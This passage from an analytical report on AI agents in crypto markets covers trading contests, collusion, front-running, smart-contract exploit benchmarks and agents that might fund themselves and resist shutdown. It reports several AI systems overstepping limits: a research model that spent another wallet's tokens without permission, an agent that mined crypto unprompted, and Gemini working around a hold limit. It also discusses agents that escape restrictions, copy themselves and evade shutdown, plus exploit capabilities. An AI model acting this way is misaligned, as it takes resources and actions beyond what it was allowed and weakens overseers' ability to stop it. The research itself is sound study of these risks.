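Season 2 had not begun by late November 2026. Nof1 plans to enter its own models, with web search and more time to reason, and later to offer tools that let the public build trading agents. SUI Group, a listed company that invests in the SUI cryptocurrency, co-led a $15 million investment in Nof1 in May. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, says that "LLMs can't really make money by themselves" and need sophisticated software around them. Nof1 hopes to sell such software, but its contests do support his claim that LLMs can't really make money alone.

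### What 17 days can show about skill

Nof1 warns against using one season to name a best trader, and a rough calculation shows why. A backtest replays past prices to see how a strategy would have done. In a backtest of 2025, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, measured an annual volatility of about 189% for a leveraged trader based on Qwen. Volatility is the standard deviation of returns, and it grows with the square root of time, so over 17 days it would be:

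189% × √(17/365) ≈ 41%

An unskilled trader with this volatility and an average return of zero would finish between −41% and +41% about two thirds of the time. Qwen's 22% gain is well inside that range. The best of six such traders, acting independently, would gain about 52% on average.

A longer contest would help distinguish skill from luck, but slowly. Researchers usually want a t-statistic (the average return divided by its standard error) of about 2 before they treat a gain as more than luck. A trader whose expected annual gain equals its annual volatility, an excellent record, would need four years to reach an expected t-statistic of 2. After 17 days, its expected t-statistic would be about 0.2.

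The widespread losses are better evidence than the rankings because they are consistent with heavy trading and high fees. Still, the 32 results in Season 1.5 come from eight models trading the same few assets during the same two weeks, so they amount to far fewer than 32 independent tests.

The results also depend on the prompt, and a different one could have produced a different winner. Several models misread price lists that ran from newest to oldest, even though the prompt explained the order. In one trial, Nof1 limited Gemini 2.5 Flash to three "hold" decisions in a row. The model's reasoning included objections to the limit, and it then issued a planning command to break the sequence and went back to holding.

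Other contests have produced different rankings. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) reports on ten models that each traded a $100,000 account for six weeks, mainly in currencies. Qwen gained 9.9%. DeepSeek had been the runner-up in Alpha Arena's first season, but a later version came last in the HKU test, losing 15.1%. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 trading contests, and ThinkAdvisor reports that each had at least one profitable model. The median model made money in only two of them.

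### Trading compared with simply holding

Empire's *AI trades on Hyperliquid* presented Alpha Arena as a test against buying and holding bitcoin, but Sina says the first season had no bitcoin benchmark for the same period. The benchmark matters because a trader that gains 20% while bitcoin gains 30% would have done better to hold bitcoin.

*Can AI Make Money in Crypto?* tests 32 trading methods on ten large cryptocurrencies, starting with a backtest of 2025. The researchers then paper-traded the better methods from each category, using live prices and simulated money, from June 4 to September 21, 2026. They fixed each method's settings in advance.

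| Method | Type | 2025 backtest | Summer 2026 paper trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding bitcoin | Benchmark | −7.6% | +30.4% |
| GATs | Machine learning | +71.7% | −8.8% |
| TCN | Machine learning | +62.9% | −33.2% |
| LSTM | Machine learning | +32.9% | +34.1% |
| MacroHFT | Reinforcement learning | −10.1% | +38.1% |
| Qwen | Language model | −68.6% | +37.8% |
| FinGPT | Language model | −15.2% | +16.9% |
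| DeepSeek | Language model | −43.3% | +9.5% |
| FinMem | Language-model agent | −20.8% | +5.3% |
| FinAgent | Language-model agent | −41.1% | +1.7% |

All five language-model systems in the table made money in summer 2026, but only Qwen beat bitcoin. Of the 14 methods with paper-trading results, three beat bitcoin. Past results were a poor guide to future ones, even with more than three months of trading. The two best methods in the backtest lost money a year later, while Qwen went from the worst result to nearly the best.

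Analysts usually separate a trader's skill from the effect of a rising market by estimating beta and alpha. Beta measures how strongly the trader's returns follow the market, and alpha is the return left over after accounting for the market's effect. A trader with a beta of 0.5 should gain about 10% when the market gains 20%, so a 12% gain would mean an alpha of roughly 2%.

Alpha can be misleading when an account's value swings widely. In the 2025 backtest, DeepSeek had an alpha of +278% even though it lost 43% of its money. This can happen because alpha uses average returns. An account that doubles and then loses 60% has an average return of +20% per period, but it ends up 20% below where it started.

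*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) applies the same approach to US stocks, with a design meant to keep models from using knowledge of later events. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 16.9% in a run set in 2020 but showed no sign of trading skill after the market's contribution was removed. Its beta was 0.50 and its alpha was −2.3%, with a t-statistic of −0.2.

*LiveMACE* (2026) also compares models with a simple trading rule. The rule places orders at 1% steps above and below a starting price, buying as the price falls and selling as it rises. A model that can't beat this rule adds little to justify the cost of running it.

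Barton and colleagues compared ordinary Hyperliquid traders with AI agents that users had set up on the researchers' own laboratory platform to trade on Hyperliquid, mostly with simulated money. Over four days in August 2026, the agents made a profit on 41% of completed trades, compared with 50% for the sample of human traders. Over a week, 15% of the agents made money overall, compared with 53% of the people. The human sample came from a leaderboard, which may have favored better traders, but the simulation left out some trading costs, which made the agents' results look better.

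The agents lost $217,000 between June 8 and July 26, and would have lost $148,000 without fees. They also didn't adjust their position sizes for risk. Their median leverage was five times in both the calmest and the most volatile markets. Asking the model to work out how close it was to liquidation didn't change the position size it chose.

Better models may not fix this quickly. The researchers tested several leading models on 416 situations recorded from real use and found no statistically significant difference in the quality of the models' decisions.

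### When similar agents make the same trade

Agents that share a model, prompt or data source may all buy or sell at the same time. Barton and colleagues saw this happen with real money in a tournament their laboratory ran in February and March 2026. Users funded 3,505 wallets with ether, and one Qwen model made the decisions for all of them, choosing among 12 memecoins on Base.

On March 1, 1,544 wallets, or 45% of those active, bought the same coin, FEET, within an hour. The wallets' holdings also became more alike. On average, two wallets had 30% of their combined set of coins in common early in the tournament and 47% later. Part of this increase may come from the rules, since the organizers removed the weakest coin from time to time, leaving fewer to choose from.

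The researchers also counted 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least 10 wallets sold within 10 minutes. Ten wallets are only 0.3% of those active, so many of these cascades could have been small. Also, 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods that had both buyers and sellers. The tournament had no comparison group of human traders, and people also rush into memecoins together. It therefore shows that agents that share a model can crowd into a trade, but not that they do so more than people do.

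Shared information can have a similar effect even when users choose different strategies. The agents on the laboratory's Hyperliquid platform saw a short list of coins and other assets that included the top three gainers. They were 1.75 times as likely to buy the third-ranked gainer as the fourth, which was not on the list. The two were otherwise very similar, so this is good evidence that being listed caused the difference.

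The damage from selling together depends on how much money is available to buy. Suppose a pool on a decentralized exchange holds 100,000 tokens and 100,000 USDC, so the price is $1. Many such pools set prices by keeping the product of the two amounts constant:

tokens × USDC = 10,000,000,000

Five agents each hold 10,000 tokens and sell them one after another. Ignoring fees, they receive:

| Seller | USDC received | Price after the sale |
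|---|---|---|
| First | 9,091 | $0.83 |
| Second | 7,576 | $0.69 |
| Third | 6,410 | $0.59 |
| Fourth | 5,495 | $0.51 |
| Fifth | 4,762 | $0.44 |

The agents' tokens are worth $50,000 at the quoted price but bring in only $33,333. This can happen even if the agents don't sell at the same moment. If all five follow a rule to sell when the price drops 15%, the first sale is enough to trigger the other four. A circuit breaker that suspended the agents after the first sharp drop could interrupt the sequence.

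Alpha Arena could not have caused a crash like this in bitcoin, because its accounts were tiny compared with the market. Its models also traded very differently from one another. Claude rarely took short positions, for example, while Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini often did. The risk is greater when agents trade small tokens or when many agents use the same model.

### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

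Trading programs might also harm other people by competing too little. A market maker offers to buy an asset at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference, called the spread. Competition normally narrows the spread. If two programs each learn that undercutting the other lowers profits, they might both keep the spread wide without communicating.

The main experiment on this idea involved shops rather than traders. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two simulated firms set prices repeatedly. Each firm used Q-learning, a method that tries different actions and keeps a running estimate of the reward from each one in each situation. The programs could choose among 15 prices and see the prices from the previous round, and they had no instructions to cooperate.

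The researchers measured the outcome on a scale from ordinary competition to monopoly:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

In the main version, the programs captured about 85% of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn. The figure fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both gradually returned to the high price over the next several rounds. This suggests that the programs had learned to punish undercutting, rather than simply failing to find the competitive price.

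Learning took about 850,000 rounds on average, which would take three to five years at Alpha Arena's pace of one decision every two or three minutes. Language models may learn much faster because their training already includes material about pricing. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices for competing firms in simulations of 300 rounds. Prices rose above the competitive level, and small changes to the wording of the prompt affected how far they rose.

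In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied algorithmic collusion in a simulated financial market. Their trading programs had private information about an asset's value and learned to trade on it cautiously, because aggressive trading moved the price and reduced everyone's profit. Sometimes the programs learned to punish aggressive trading. In other cases, a shared flaw in how they learned led them to give up on aggressive trades after a few unlucky results. In both cases, market prices reflected less of what the traders knew.

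None of these three experiments used a real market, but German gas stations provide some evidence from one. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) inferred from price patterns which stations had adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it. That fits the simulations, but it doesn't show how the software arrived at its prices.

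It is unclear whether crypto markets are more or less exposed to collusion between trading programs than other markets. On many decentralized exchanges, anyone can add money and compete for the fees, which should make high spreads difficult to maintain. But public records let each program detect immediately when a rival undercuts it, which makes it easier to punish the rival.

### Trading against a visible strategy

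Someone who knows what an agent is about to buy can front-run it, which means buying first and then selling at a higher price. Front-running has been common on Ethereum for years because pending transactions are often public. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) documented bots that bid against one another in fees to get their transactions processed first.

In the pool from the earlier example, an agent that spends 10,000 USDC would normally get 9,091 tokens. If a front-runner spends 10,000 USDC just before it, the agent gets only 7,576 tokens, or 17% fewer. The front-runner then sells its tokens for 11,803 USDC, a profit of about $1,800 before fees.

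The agent can protect itself by setting the minimum number of tokens it will accept, so that the trade fails if the price has moved too far. This works well against someone who buys just before the agent does, but less well against someone who has studied the agent's strategy and bought the token hours earlier, because the agent may treat the higher price as normal.

A collective investment algorithm, or CoinAlg, trades for a group of investors who share one strategy, as ai16z planned to do. *The CoinAlg Bind* (Fábrega, Austgen et al., 2026) proves that such an algorithm cannot guarantee fairness among investors without losing profit to arbitrage, meaning outsiders trading on what they know about its next move. Keeping the strategy secret would prevent this arbitrage, but the algorithm could then no longer guarantee fairness.

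The proof has two parts. If the whole strategy is public, arbitrageurs can predict the trades and take some of the profit, as in the example above. If part of it is secret, an insider who knows that part can do the same at the other investors' expense. Fairness here means only that no insider can profit from knowing more about the algorithm than the others do. It doesn't cover how the fund divides its gains.

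The result assumes that the algorithm's trades move the price and that people who can predict them can trade first. The secret version also requires an insider willing to cheat. A small fund that trades bitcoin may lose almost nothing either way, so the conflict matters most for large funds in small markets. The estimates of both kinds of loss use real market data from Uniswap, but the attacks are modeled, so they don't show how often anyone has exploited an AI fund in this way.

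Yu and colleagues point out that an agent with a public wallet address is exposed to front-running because others can study its trades. Many agent projects publish their addresses to prove that they really trade, which helps investors check on an agent but also helps others trade against it. Alpha Arena also published its models' reasoning and exit plans, but others had little to gain from this information because the accounts were only $10,000 each and traded very liquid coins.

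Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, argues that people who find a profitable trading strategy will stop talking about it, according to ThinkAdvisor. Public contests could therefore miss the most successful trading agents. Their results are good evidence about widely available models with simple prompts, but weaker evidence about what a well-funded firm can do in private.

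### Liquidity and price correction

Automated trading can also help other traders. After the five agents in the earlier example sell, the pool's price is $0.44. If the token still trades for $1 elsewhere, an arbitrage bot can buy 50,000 tokens from the pool for $33,333 and sell them for up to $50,000. Its purchase brings the pool's price back to $1, so the next person to sell there gets a fair price. The bot's profit of up to $16,667 equals what the five agents lost by selling together.

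There is good evidence for such benefits in stock markets. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) studied the New York Stock Exchange's gradual switch to automatic price quotes in 2003. Because stocks switched at different times, the effect of algorithms could be separated from other market changes. More algorithmic trading narrowed spreads, especially for large stocks, which made trading cheaper for everyone else.

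These algorithms were conventional programs, and language-model agents have mostly traded differently. In *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, every method accepted prices that others had already offered, which uses up liquidity instead of adding it. A market maker has to update its prices within a fraction of a second when news arrives, or faster traders will exploit the old ones. A model that decides every few minutes is too slow for this, although it could set the strategy for a faster program.

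## AI agents that find and exploit flaws in smart contracts

A flaw in a smart contract can let an outsider withdraw users' money. In November 2025, for example, an attacker used a rounding error to take more than $120 million from Balancer, a cryptocurrency trading service. AI agents can now find many such flaws and write working attacks on them, at least in simulation, but it is less clear how much an attacker could earn this way.

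Smart contracts hold money, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in one can take the money directly. Someone who breaks into a web browser still has to turn control of a computer into money, and the value of the flaw depends on whose computer it is. A smart contract's compiled code is on the blockchain for anyone to download, and its readable source code is often public too. In *CyberChainBench*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found published source code for 79% of 541 robbed contracts. Researchers can also copy a blockchain as it stood at a past moment, run an attack on the copy and count the proceeds in dollars without touching anyone's funds.

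### SCONE-bench

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench, a set of 405 contracts that attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025. They did the work in research programs run by Anthropic and MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. In each test, an agent received a contract's source code and details of its balances, and had 60 minutes to write a program that would take money from it. The program ran on a copy of the blockchain, and the agent passed if it gained at least 0.1 ether, or 0.1 BNB for contracts on Binance's network.

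Ten models, with eight attempts each per contract, together broke 207 of the 405 contracts and took a simulated $550.1 million. Much of that total may come from memorization, because security researchers publish detailed accounts of past thefts, and these may have been in the models' training data. Xiao and colleagues therefore also counted only thefts that happened after the models' training data ended, using a cutoff of June 1, 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5 and March 1 for the others. Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together broke 19 of the 34 remaining contracts, worth up to $4.6 million. Opus 4.5 alone broke 13 of the 20 contracts whose thefts happened after its own cutoff, for $3.7 million.

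Simulated revenue on the 2025 thefts doubled about every 1.3 months over the year. This trend is fragile because two contracts accounted for 92% of the $4.6 million, while the other 17 averaged about $22,000 each. On the largest contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million, and Opus took $3.5 million, nearly all of its total, by emptying many trading pools that shared the same weakness.

SCONE-bench leaves out thefts that relied on stolen keys or on deceiving people, and its agents were told which contract to attack. Its results are therefore too narrow to support the researchers' conclusion that current agents could have carried out more than half of 2025's blockchain exploits on their own.

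### A search without a list of victims

To see how agents do without that help, the team tested them on contracts with no known flaws. The team started with 9.4 million contracts that developers had put on Binance's network between April and October 2025, and kept 2,849 tokens that had traded recently, had public source code and had at least $1,000 available on decentralized exchanges. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each examined every contract once. Both found two previously unknown flaws, worth $3,694 in simulation.

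Both flaws were real, and the larger was worth about $2,500. That token's developers did not reply to a warning, and an anonymous ethical hacker later withdrew the money at risk and returned it to its owners. The researchers could not find a way to contact the developer of the other contract. Four days after the agents found that flaw, an attacker discovered it independently and took about $1,000.

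### EVMbench and newer models

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a test that the company built with the crypto investment firm Paradigm. Agents must find, fix or exploit 117 serious flaws drawn from 40 audits. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on exploiting flaws, up from 33.3% for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. Agents did worse at the other two tasks. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 found 45.6% of the flaws at launch and GPT-5.3-Codex fixed 41.5%.

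Most of these audits were public before the models' training data ended. The answers also contain errors, according to OpenZeppelin (2026), a firm that audits contracts and is developing its own AI tools. Its researchers reviewed part of the set and judged four of the "high-severity" flaws invalid because the described attacks would not work.

Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, repeated the exploit tests, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored between 41% and 50%, depending on how much reasoning they allowed it. They then tried five models on 22 real thefts that happened after the models were released. Opus 4.6 identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases the researchers could grade. But no model produced a profitable attack in 110 attempts of up to six hours each.

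That result is hard to reconcile with SCONE-bench, where the older Opus 4.5 had exploited 13 of 20 contracts. The two tests involved different thefts and gave the agents different amounts of help. SCONE-bench gave each agent eight attempts, a summary of the contract's finances, a tool for finding the best trades and a starting balance of a million ether or BNB. The agents that Peng and colleagues tested had to gather much of this themselves, and many gave up after failed transactions. SCONE-bench is probably the better guide to what a serious attacker could do, because such an attacker could build similar tools and try repeatedly.

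Newer models have since scored above zero. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) updated SCONE-bench with 12 thefts reported after January 1, 2026, the training cutoff of the latest model tested. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organizations, succeeded on all 12 within eight attempts each. It took a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model. Anthropic was testing its own model, but the outside research group Epoch AI also considers Mythos Preview a big jump in the ability to exploit weaknesses in code.

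Huang and colleagues compared models from several companies in June 2026. For the exploit task, they told each agent which function was faulty and what type of flaw it had.

| Model | Flaws identified | Exploit score | Simulated revenue, 200 contracts | Cost per exploit task | Flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 37.5% | 43.7% | $57.4 million | $2.39 | 23.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.8% | 42.3% | $45.5 million | $4.45 | 21.3% |
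| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.6% | 36.6% | $44.7 million | $0.37 | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.2% | 20.2% | $10.7 million | $14.92 | 1.1% |

The exploit score is the average share of the original thief's profit that the agent reproduced. Opus 4.7 scored 44.9% on older thefts and 38.8% on those from 2025 onward, which the researchers treat as unseen. But some of the later thefts may have been in its training data, since Cheng and colleagues put the latest training cutoff among Anthropic's models a full year later.

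Models have improved again since June. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on a browser's software. Mythos Preview had easily beaten other models on that test in May. Exploiting browser flaws requires different knowledge from exploiting contract flaws, but Astra can probably also do better on contracts than the models in the table.

### When a search pays for itself

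A thief who searches many contracts can expect to make, on each one:

expected profit = (chance of finding a usable flaw × average revenue from a flaw) − cost of the search

GPT-5's search of recent contracts supplies all three numbers. It found 2 flaws in 2,849 contracts, they brought in $1,847 each on average, and each run cost $1.22:

(2 / 2,849 × $1,847) − $1.22 ≈ $0.08

Over the whole search, revenue was $3,694 and costs were $3,476, leaving a profit of $218. That would not pay for the time needed to set up the system, and missing either of the two flaws would have meant a loss. Two finds are also too few to give a reliable success rate.

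The result depends on costs much more than the small profit suggests. Xiao and colleagues found that the number of tokens (the units of text that AI companies bill for) needed for a successful attack fell 70.2% over four generations of Claude models. An attacker could also use a cheap preliminary check to skip unpromising contracts. The table applies these savings to GPT-5's search, assuming it would still find both flaws.

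| Scenario | Cost of search | Profit | Revenue per flaw needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | $3,476 | $218 | $1,738 |
| Half the contracts skipped | $1,738 | $1,956 | $869 |
| 70.2% fewer tokens | $1,036 | $2,658 | $518 |
| Both savings | $518 | $3,176 | $259 |

The 70.2% saving may not carry over in full, because the researchers measured it on successful attacks, while almost all the spending in a search goes on contracts where the agent finds nothing. Still, the last column shows how cheaper models make small contracts worth searching. The median theft in Huang and colleagues' collection was $49,000. A skilled person would rarely spend days looking for a flaw worth $500, but an agent that costs cents per contract could look for one.

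Ryan Kirkley, who runs the crypto company Global Settlement Network, makes the same argument about hacking individuals in The Block's *AI agents could make today's billion-dollar crypto hacks look like 'pennies'* (2026). He says a person with $20,000 wasn't worth a hacker's time before, but "now I can have an agent that goes after everyone."

In the June comparison, DeepSeek V4 Pro achieved more than four fifths of GPT-5.5's exploit score at less than a sixth of the cost. It is also harder to control, because it is an open model that attackers can run on their own machines, where no company can monitor its use or cut off their access.

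Only the first thief to exploit a flaw gets the money, and rivals with the same model will tend to find the same flaws. Developers can search for them too. Falling costs may therefore shorten the time a flaw survives more than they raise the average thief's profit.

### Why simulated revenue overstates a thief's profit

The multimillion-dollar totals omit the cost of finding vulnerable contracts, because researchers chose ones they already knew were vulnerable. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore cannot calculate profit from the main benchmark. Their $4.6 million also combines the best results from three models, and several models may have "stolen" the same money, which in reality could be stolen only once.

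On a live blockchain, unlike a copied one, others can react to an attack. A rival bot might front-run it and take the money, the contract's operators might pause the contract, or a stablecoin issuer might freeze the proceeds. The thief then has to turn what is left into spendable money without being identified. Many attacks also need a large sum to start with. Attackers can often borrow it for the length of a single transaction, but they can't count on having the million ether that SCONE-bench provided.

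SCONE-bench avoids a common way of overstating what tokens are worth. It counts only ether or BNB, so an agent that steals an obscure token has to sell it in the simulation at whatever price the market offers. The quoted values of the tokens that Lobstar Wilde gave away were not reduced to reflect what a sale would bring.

Simulations can also understate how much an attack would earn, because they test a contract at a single moment. The larger of the two new flaws was worth about $2,500 in October 2025 but could have yielded nearly $19,000 in June, when the token had more money in its trading pools.

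### Has an agent done this for real?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case of investigators firmly attributing a theft from a smart contract to an AI agent acting on its own. In the nearest incident, in June, an internal OpenAI research model needed to pay network fees to test a trading app and spent tokens from somebody else's wallet without permission. The model did not exploit a flaw in a contract. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the tokens were on a test network and had little real value.

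The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that such thefts haven't happened. A blockchain records the attacking transaction but not how the attacker found the flaw or wrote the code. The thief who took $1,000 four days after the agents' discovery could have worked by hand, with an AI assistant or with a fully automated search. Investigators would probably need the attacker's computer or the AI company's records to tell which, and there would be no company records if the attacker ran an open model on a private machine.

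### Auditing with the same models

A developer can run the same search before putting any money into a contract, and at much lower cost than thieves, who have to search thousands of contracts to find one they can profitably attack. At GPT-5's $1.22 per run, examining a single contract 100 times would cost $122. An agent that produces a working attack in simulation also proves that the flaw is real, whereas a written warning may be a false alarm.

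But a developer has to find every flaw, because an attacker needs only one. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, the best model found 47.5% of EVMbench's flaws, and that score doesn't account for false alarms. Opus 4.6 marked one faulty part of a contract as secure, which could leave the contract's developer worse off than having no audit. The researchers recommend using agents for a first pass and people for the parts that depend on how a particular project works. Two of the three researchers have ties to BlockSec, a blockchain security firm, so they have an interest in that advice. The test results do support it. In EVMbench's own experiments, hints from people raised one agent's exploit score from 65.2% to 95.7%.

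Fixing a flaw can be harder than finding it. In Huang and colleagues' test, a repair counted only if it stopped the original attack and past legitimate transactions still worked. Gemini 3.1 Pro's repairs blocked the attack in 98.9% of cases, but only 1.1% also preserved normal use. Results were better on EVMbench, where GPT-5.2 fixed 90.2% of the flaws when the broken mechanism was already identified. Replaying real transactions is the tougher check and is closer to what a contract's users would need.

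A repair helps only if someone can install it, and only 153 of the 541 robbed contracts (28%) used a design that lets an administrator replace the code. For most of the others, an audit would have had to find the flaw before launch. Once such a contract holds money, its operators can pause it, if they built in that option, or ask users to withdraw. A public warning also alerts thieves, so ethical hackers sometimes take the money first and return it, as one did with the larger flaw that the agents found in 2025.

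## Agents that could fund themselves and resist shutdown

An AI agent that earns cryptocurrency could spend it on the computers and the model it needs to run. If it earned enough, it could keep running after its owner lost interest, and it could start copies that would continue if someone shut down the original. Models have done parts of this in tests, but there is no public record of an agent doing all of it without human help.

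### The pyramid-scheme example

Marino and Juels argue that access to cryptocurrency and smart contracts creates "categorically new vectors of AI harm". In their main example, a person tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings however it sees fit. The agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract, which defrauds its investors. The example illustrates three kinds of harm, which they call autonomy, anonymity and automaticity.

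Because the agent is autonomous, people may be unable to stop its activity or undo its effects. The contract stays on the blockchain, and the agent can keep collecting money and use it for something worse. Even if someone shuts the agent down, the contract may keep taking money from new victims.

Anonymity may prevent investigators from tracing the contract to the agent that wrote it. They may not even know whether an agent or a person is responsible, which would make it hard to judge how common such schemes are.

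A smart contract guarantees payment automatically, so strangers can work for the agent without trusting it. Marino and Juels imagine the agent using the scheme's proceeds to offer a bounty for a crime, and the bounty might still be paid after the agent is gone. Other suppliers would be innocent, such as a company that sells computing and might not know that its customer is an AI agent.

### Old harms or new ones

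The example assumes that an agent might choose fraud without being told to. Marino and Juels mention that Alibaba researchers found that an agent they were developing had begun mining cryptocurrency without any instruction. That is evidence that an agent can seek money on its own, but not that it would defraud people to get it. Marino and Juels acknowledge that critics consider such risks overblown or expect better training to solve them. Much of Marino and Juels's argument would hold even if the critics were right, because a criminal could order an agent to run the scheme.

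The claim that nobody can remove the contract is mostly right. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) cites the 2016 theft from The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract, which Ethereum's users could reverse only by adopting a disputed change to the whole network. But a pyramid scheme needs a steady supply of new participants, and a contract can't recruit them by itself. Somebody has to run a website and promote the scheme, and authorities can act against the website and the promoters. The scheme would therefore do much more damage if the agent kept running.

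Agents are hard to tell from people in payment records, as the wide gap between Hodge's two estimates of agents' x402 spending showed, but tracing the money is often easier.

Paying strangers to commit crimes through a smart contract is harder than the example suggests, because the contract can't detect on its own whether a crime took place. Allen and colleagues explain that the contract would need an oracle, a service that supplies a blockchain with outside information, and probably an AI model to interpret news reports. Oracle operators could have their models refuse such requests, but someone could also set up an oracle without such restrictions.

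Some critics say all three are familiar blockchain harms carried out by a new actor. Forsage, for example, was a pyramid scheme that people ran through smart contracts before language-model agents existed. Marino and Juels reply that the new harms come from combining blockchains with the traits of agents, which can operate in large numbers, make mistakes, pursue goals nobody gave them and develop dangerous abilities.

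This reply is only partly convincing. Fraudsters can already use ordinary scripts to launch scams in bulk, and victims lose their money in the same way whoever wrote the contract. Enforcement is different, though. Police can arrest a fraudster, and the threat of arrest deters others, but if no person is running the agent, the authorities have to find and stop the software itself. So the pyramid scheme isn't "categorically new", but the term could reasonably describe an agent that nobody can shut down, if such an agent is possible.

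### Unstoppable and self-sovereign agents

Allen and colleagues use the term "unstoppable autonomous agent" for an AI agent that people cannot shut down and that may also have a wallet, social media accounts and other tools. They write that one could arise if someone released it on purpose, or if an agent built to provide a service escaped its restrictions and copied itself.

Their survey, revised in August 2026, also rejects the popular claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. It distinguishes an agent's ability to act on its own judgment from its ability to resist tampering and shutdown, and a wallet provides neither. An agent with a wallet can pay without asking for approval, but whoever runs its servers can still switch them off. Juels is an editor of the survey, and the two papers are compatible because money does not itself make an agent unstoppable but could help it get what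 it needs to become so.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a similar idea in more detail. A self-sovereign agent works without supervision, covers its own costs, can move or copy itself between computers, and adapts when conditions change. The paper describes four levels leading up to this kind of agent.

| Level | What the agent can do | How people can stop it |
|---|---|---|
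| 1 | Carries out tasks with a sponsor's money and accounts | End the program or revoke its access |
| 2 | Earns enough to cover its costs | Have the host shut it down |
| 3 | Starts copies of itself on other computers | Shut copies down faster than new ones start |
| 4 | Also changes its methods and code as conditions change | As at level 3, but the agent adjusts to countermeasures |

Qu and colleagues call fully self-sovereign agents a "near-term possibility", mainly because the separate technologies already exist. But an agent at level 3 or 4 needs enough income, a host, access to a capable model, and a way to keep running when it loses a copy, all at the same time. Most of the evidence covers only one of these requirements at a time.

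### What it would cost each month

Qu and colleagues consider an agent self-funding when its expected revenue at least equals its operating costs:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The agent pays for running the model, outside tools and data, rented computers, transaction fees, and repeating failed work. The budget below is for an agent that runs continuously for 30 days, and uses Qu and colleagues' figure of about $1 an hour for MiniMax-M2.5, a Chinese model released in early 2026. The server price and the number of purchases are assumptions.

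| Cost | Basis | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| Model use, including failed work | $1 an hour for 720 hours | $720 |
| Small server for the agent's software and files | Assumed price | $20 |
| Data and tools | 3,000 purchases at 0.6 cents, the median x402 payment on Base in August 2026 | $18 |
| Transaction fees | 3,000 payments at 0.26 cents, the higher estimate for Base | $8 |
| Total | | $766 |

Running the model accounts for 94% of this budget, so cheap payments, the main selling point of crypto for agents, make little difference to whether an agent can support itself. Solana AI's *Open Infrastructure for Intelligence* advertises payments for a fraction of a cent, but even free payments would cut the budget by only 1%.

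Of the legal ways an agent could earn income, freelance work has the best data. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the agent succeeds if its result is at least as good. Scale AI, which helped develop the test, says the median project is worth $200 and takes a person about 11.5 hours.

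The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the top score rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in under eight months. If every project pays $200 and clients pay only for successful work, the scores imply the following.

| Model | Projects completed successfully | Expected pay per attempt | Attempts needed to earn $766 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | $32.20 | 24 |
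| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $16.60 | 47 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $12.60 | 61 |
| Best agent when the test began | 2.5% | $5.00 | 154 |

At 24 attempts a month, the agent would have 30 hours for each project, but this estimate combines one model's $1 price with another model's 16.1% score. In Huang and colleagues' tests on smart contracts, Claude Opus 4.7 cost 12 times as much per task as the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro. If the model that scored 16.1% also cost 12 times as much to run as the cheaper one, the monthly bill would be about $8,700. The agent would then need about 270 attempts a month, or one every 2 hours and 40 minutes.

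A real agent would also have to find clients, which the test does not require. Many clients would stop hiring a freelancer whose work failed five times out of six, and Qu and colleagues note that freelance platforms may ban automated accounts. But scores have risen quickly and running costs are falling, so an agent could, at least in theory, cover its costs through freelance work before long.

Actual earnings so far look much worse. An agent that blogs as samiopenlife reports income of about 2% of its costs in *79 days, $2370 spent, $50 earned*. A human owner pays the rest. Its earlier post, *What $15 a day buys you*, gives costs of $870 over the first 58 days, so either spending rose to about $71 a day after that or the two posts count costs differently. Sellers of services to other software have also earned little, with a median of $2.50 on Base in August 2026.

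Qu and colleagues cite a developer's report of a more successful agent, which published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At that rate it would earn about $870 a month, enough to cover the budget above. But the figure comes from the developer and covers only one week, and a website that pays for posts can change its rules.

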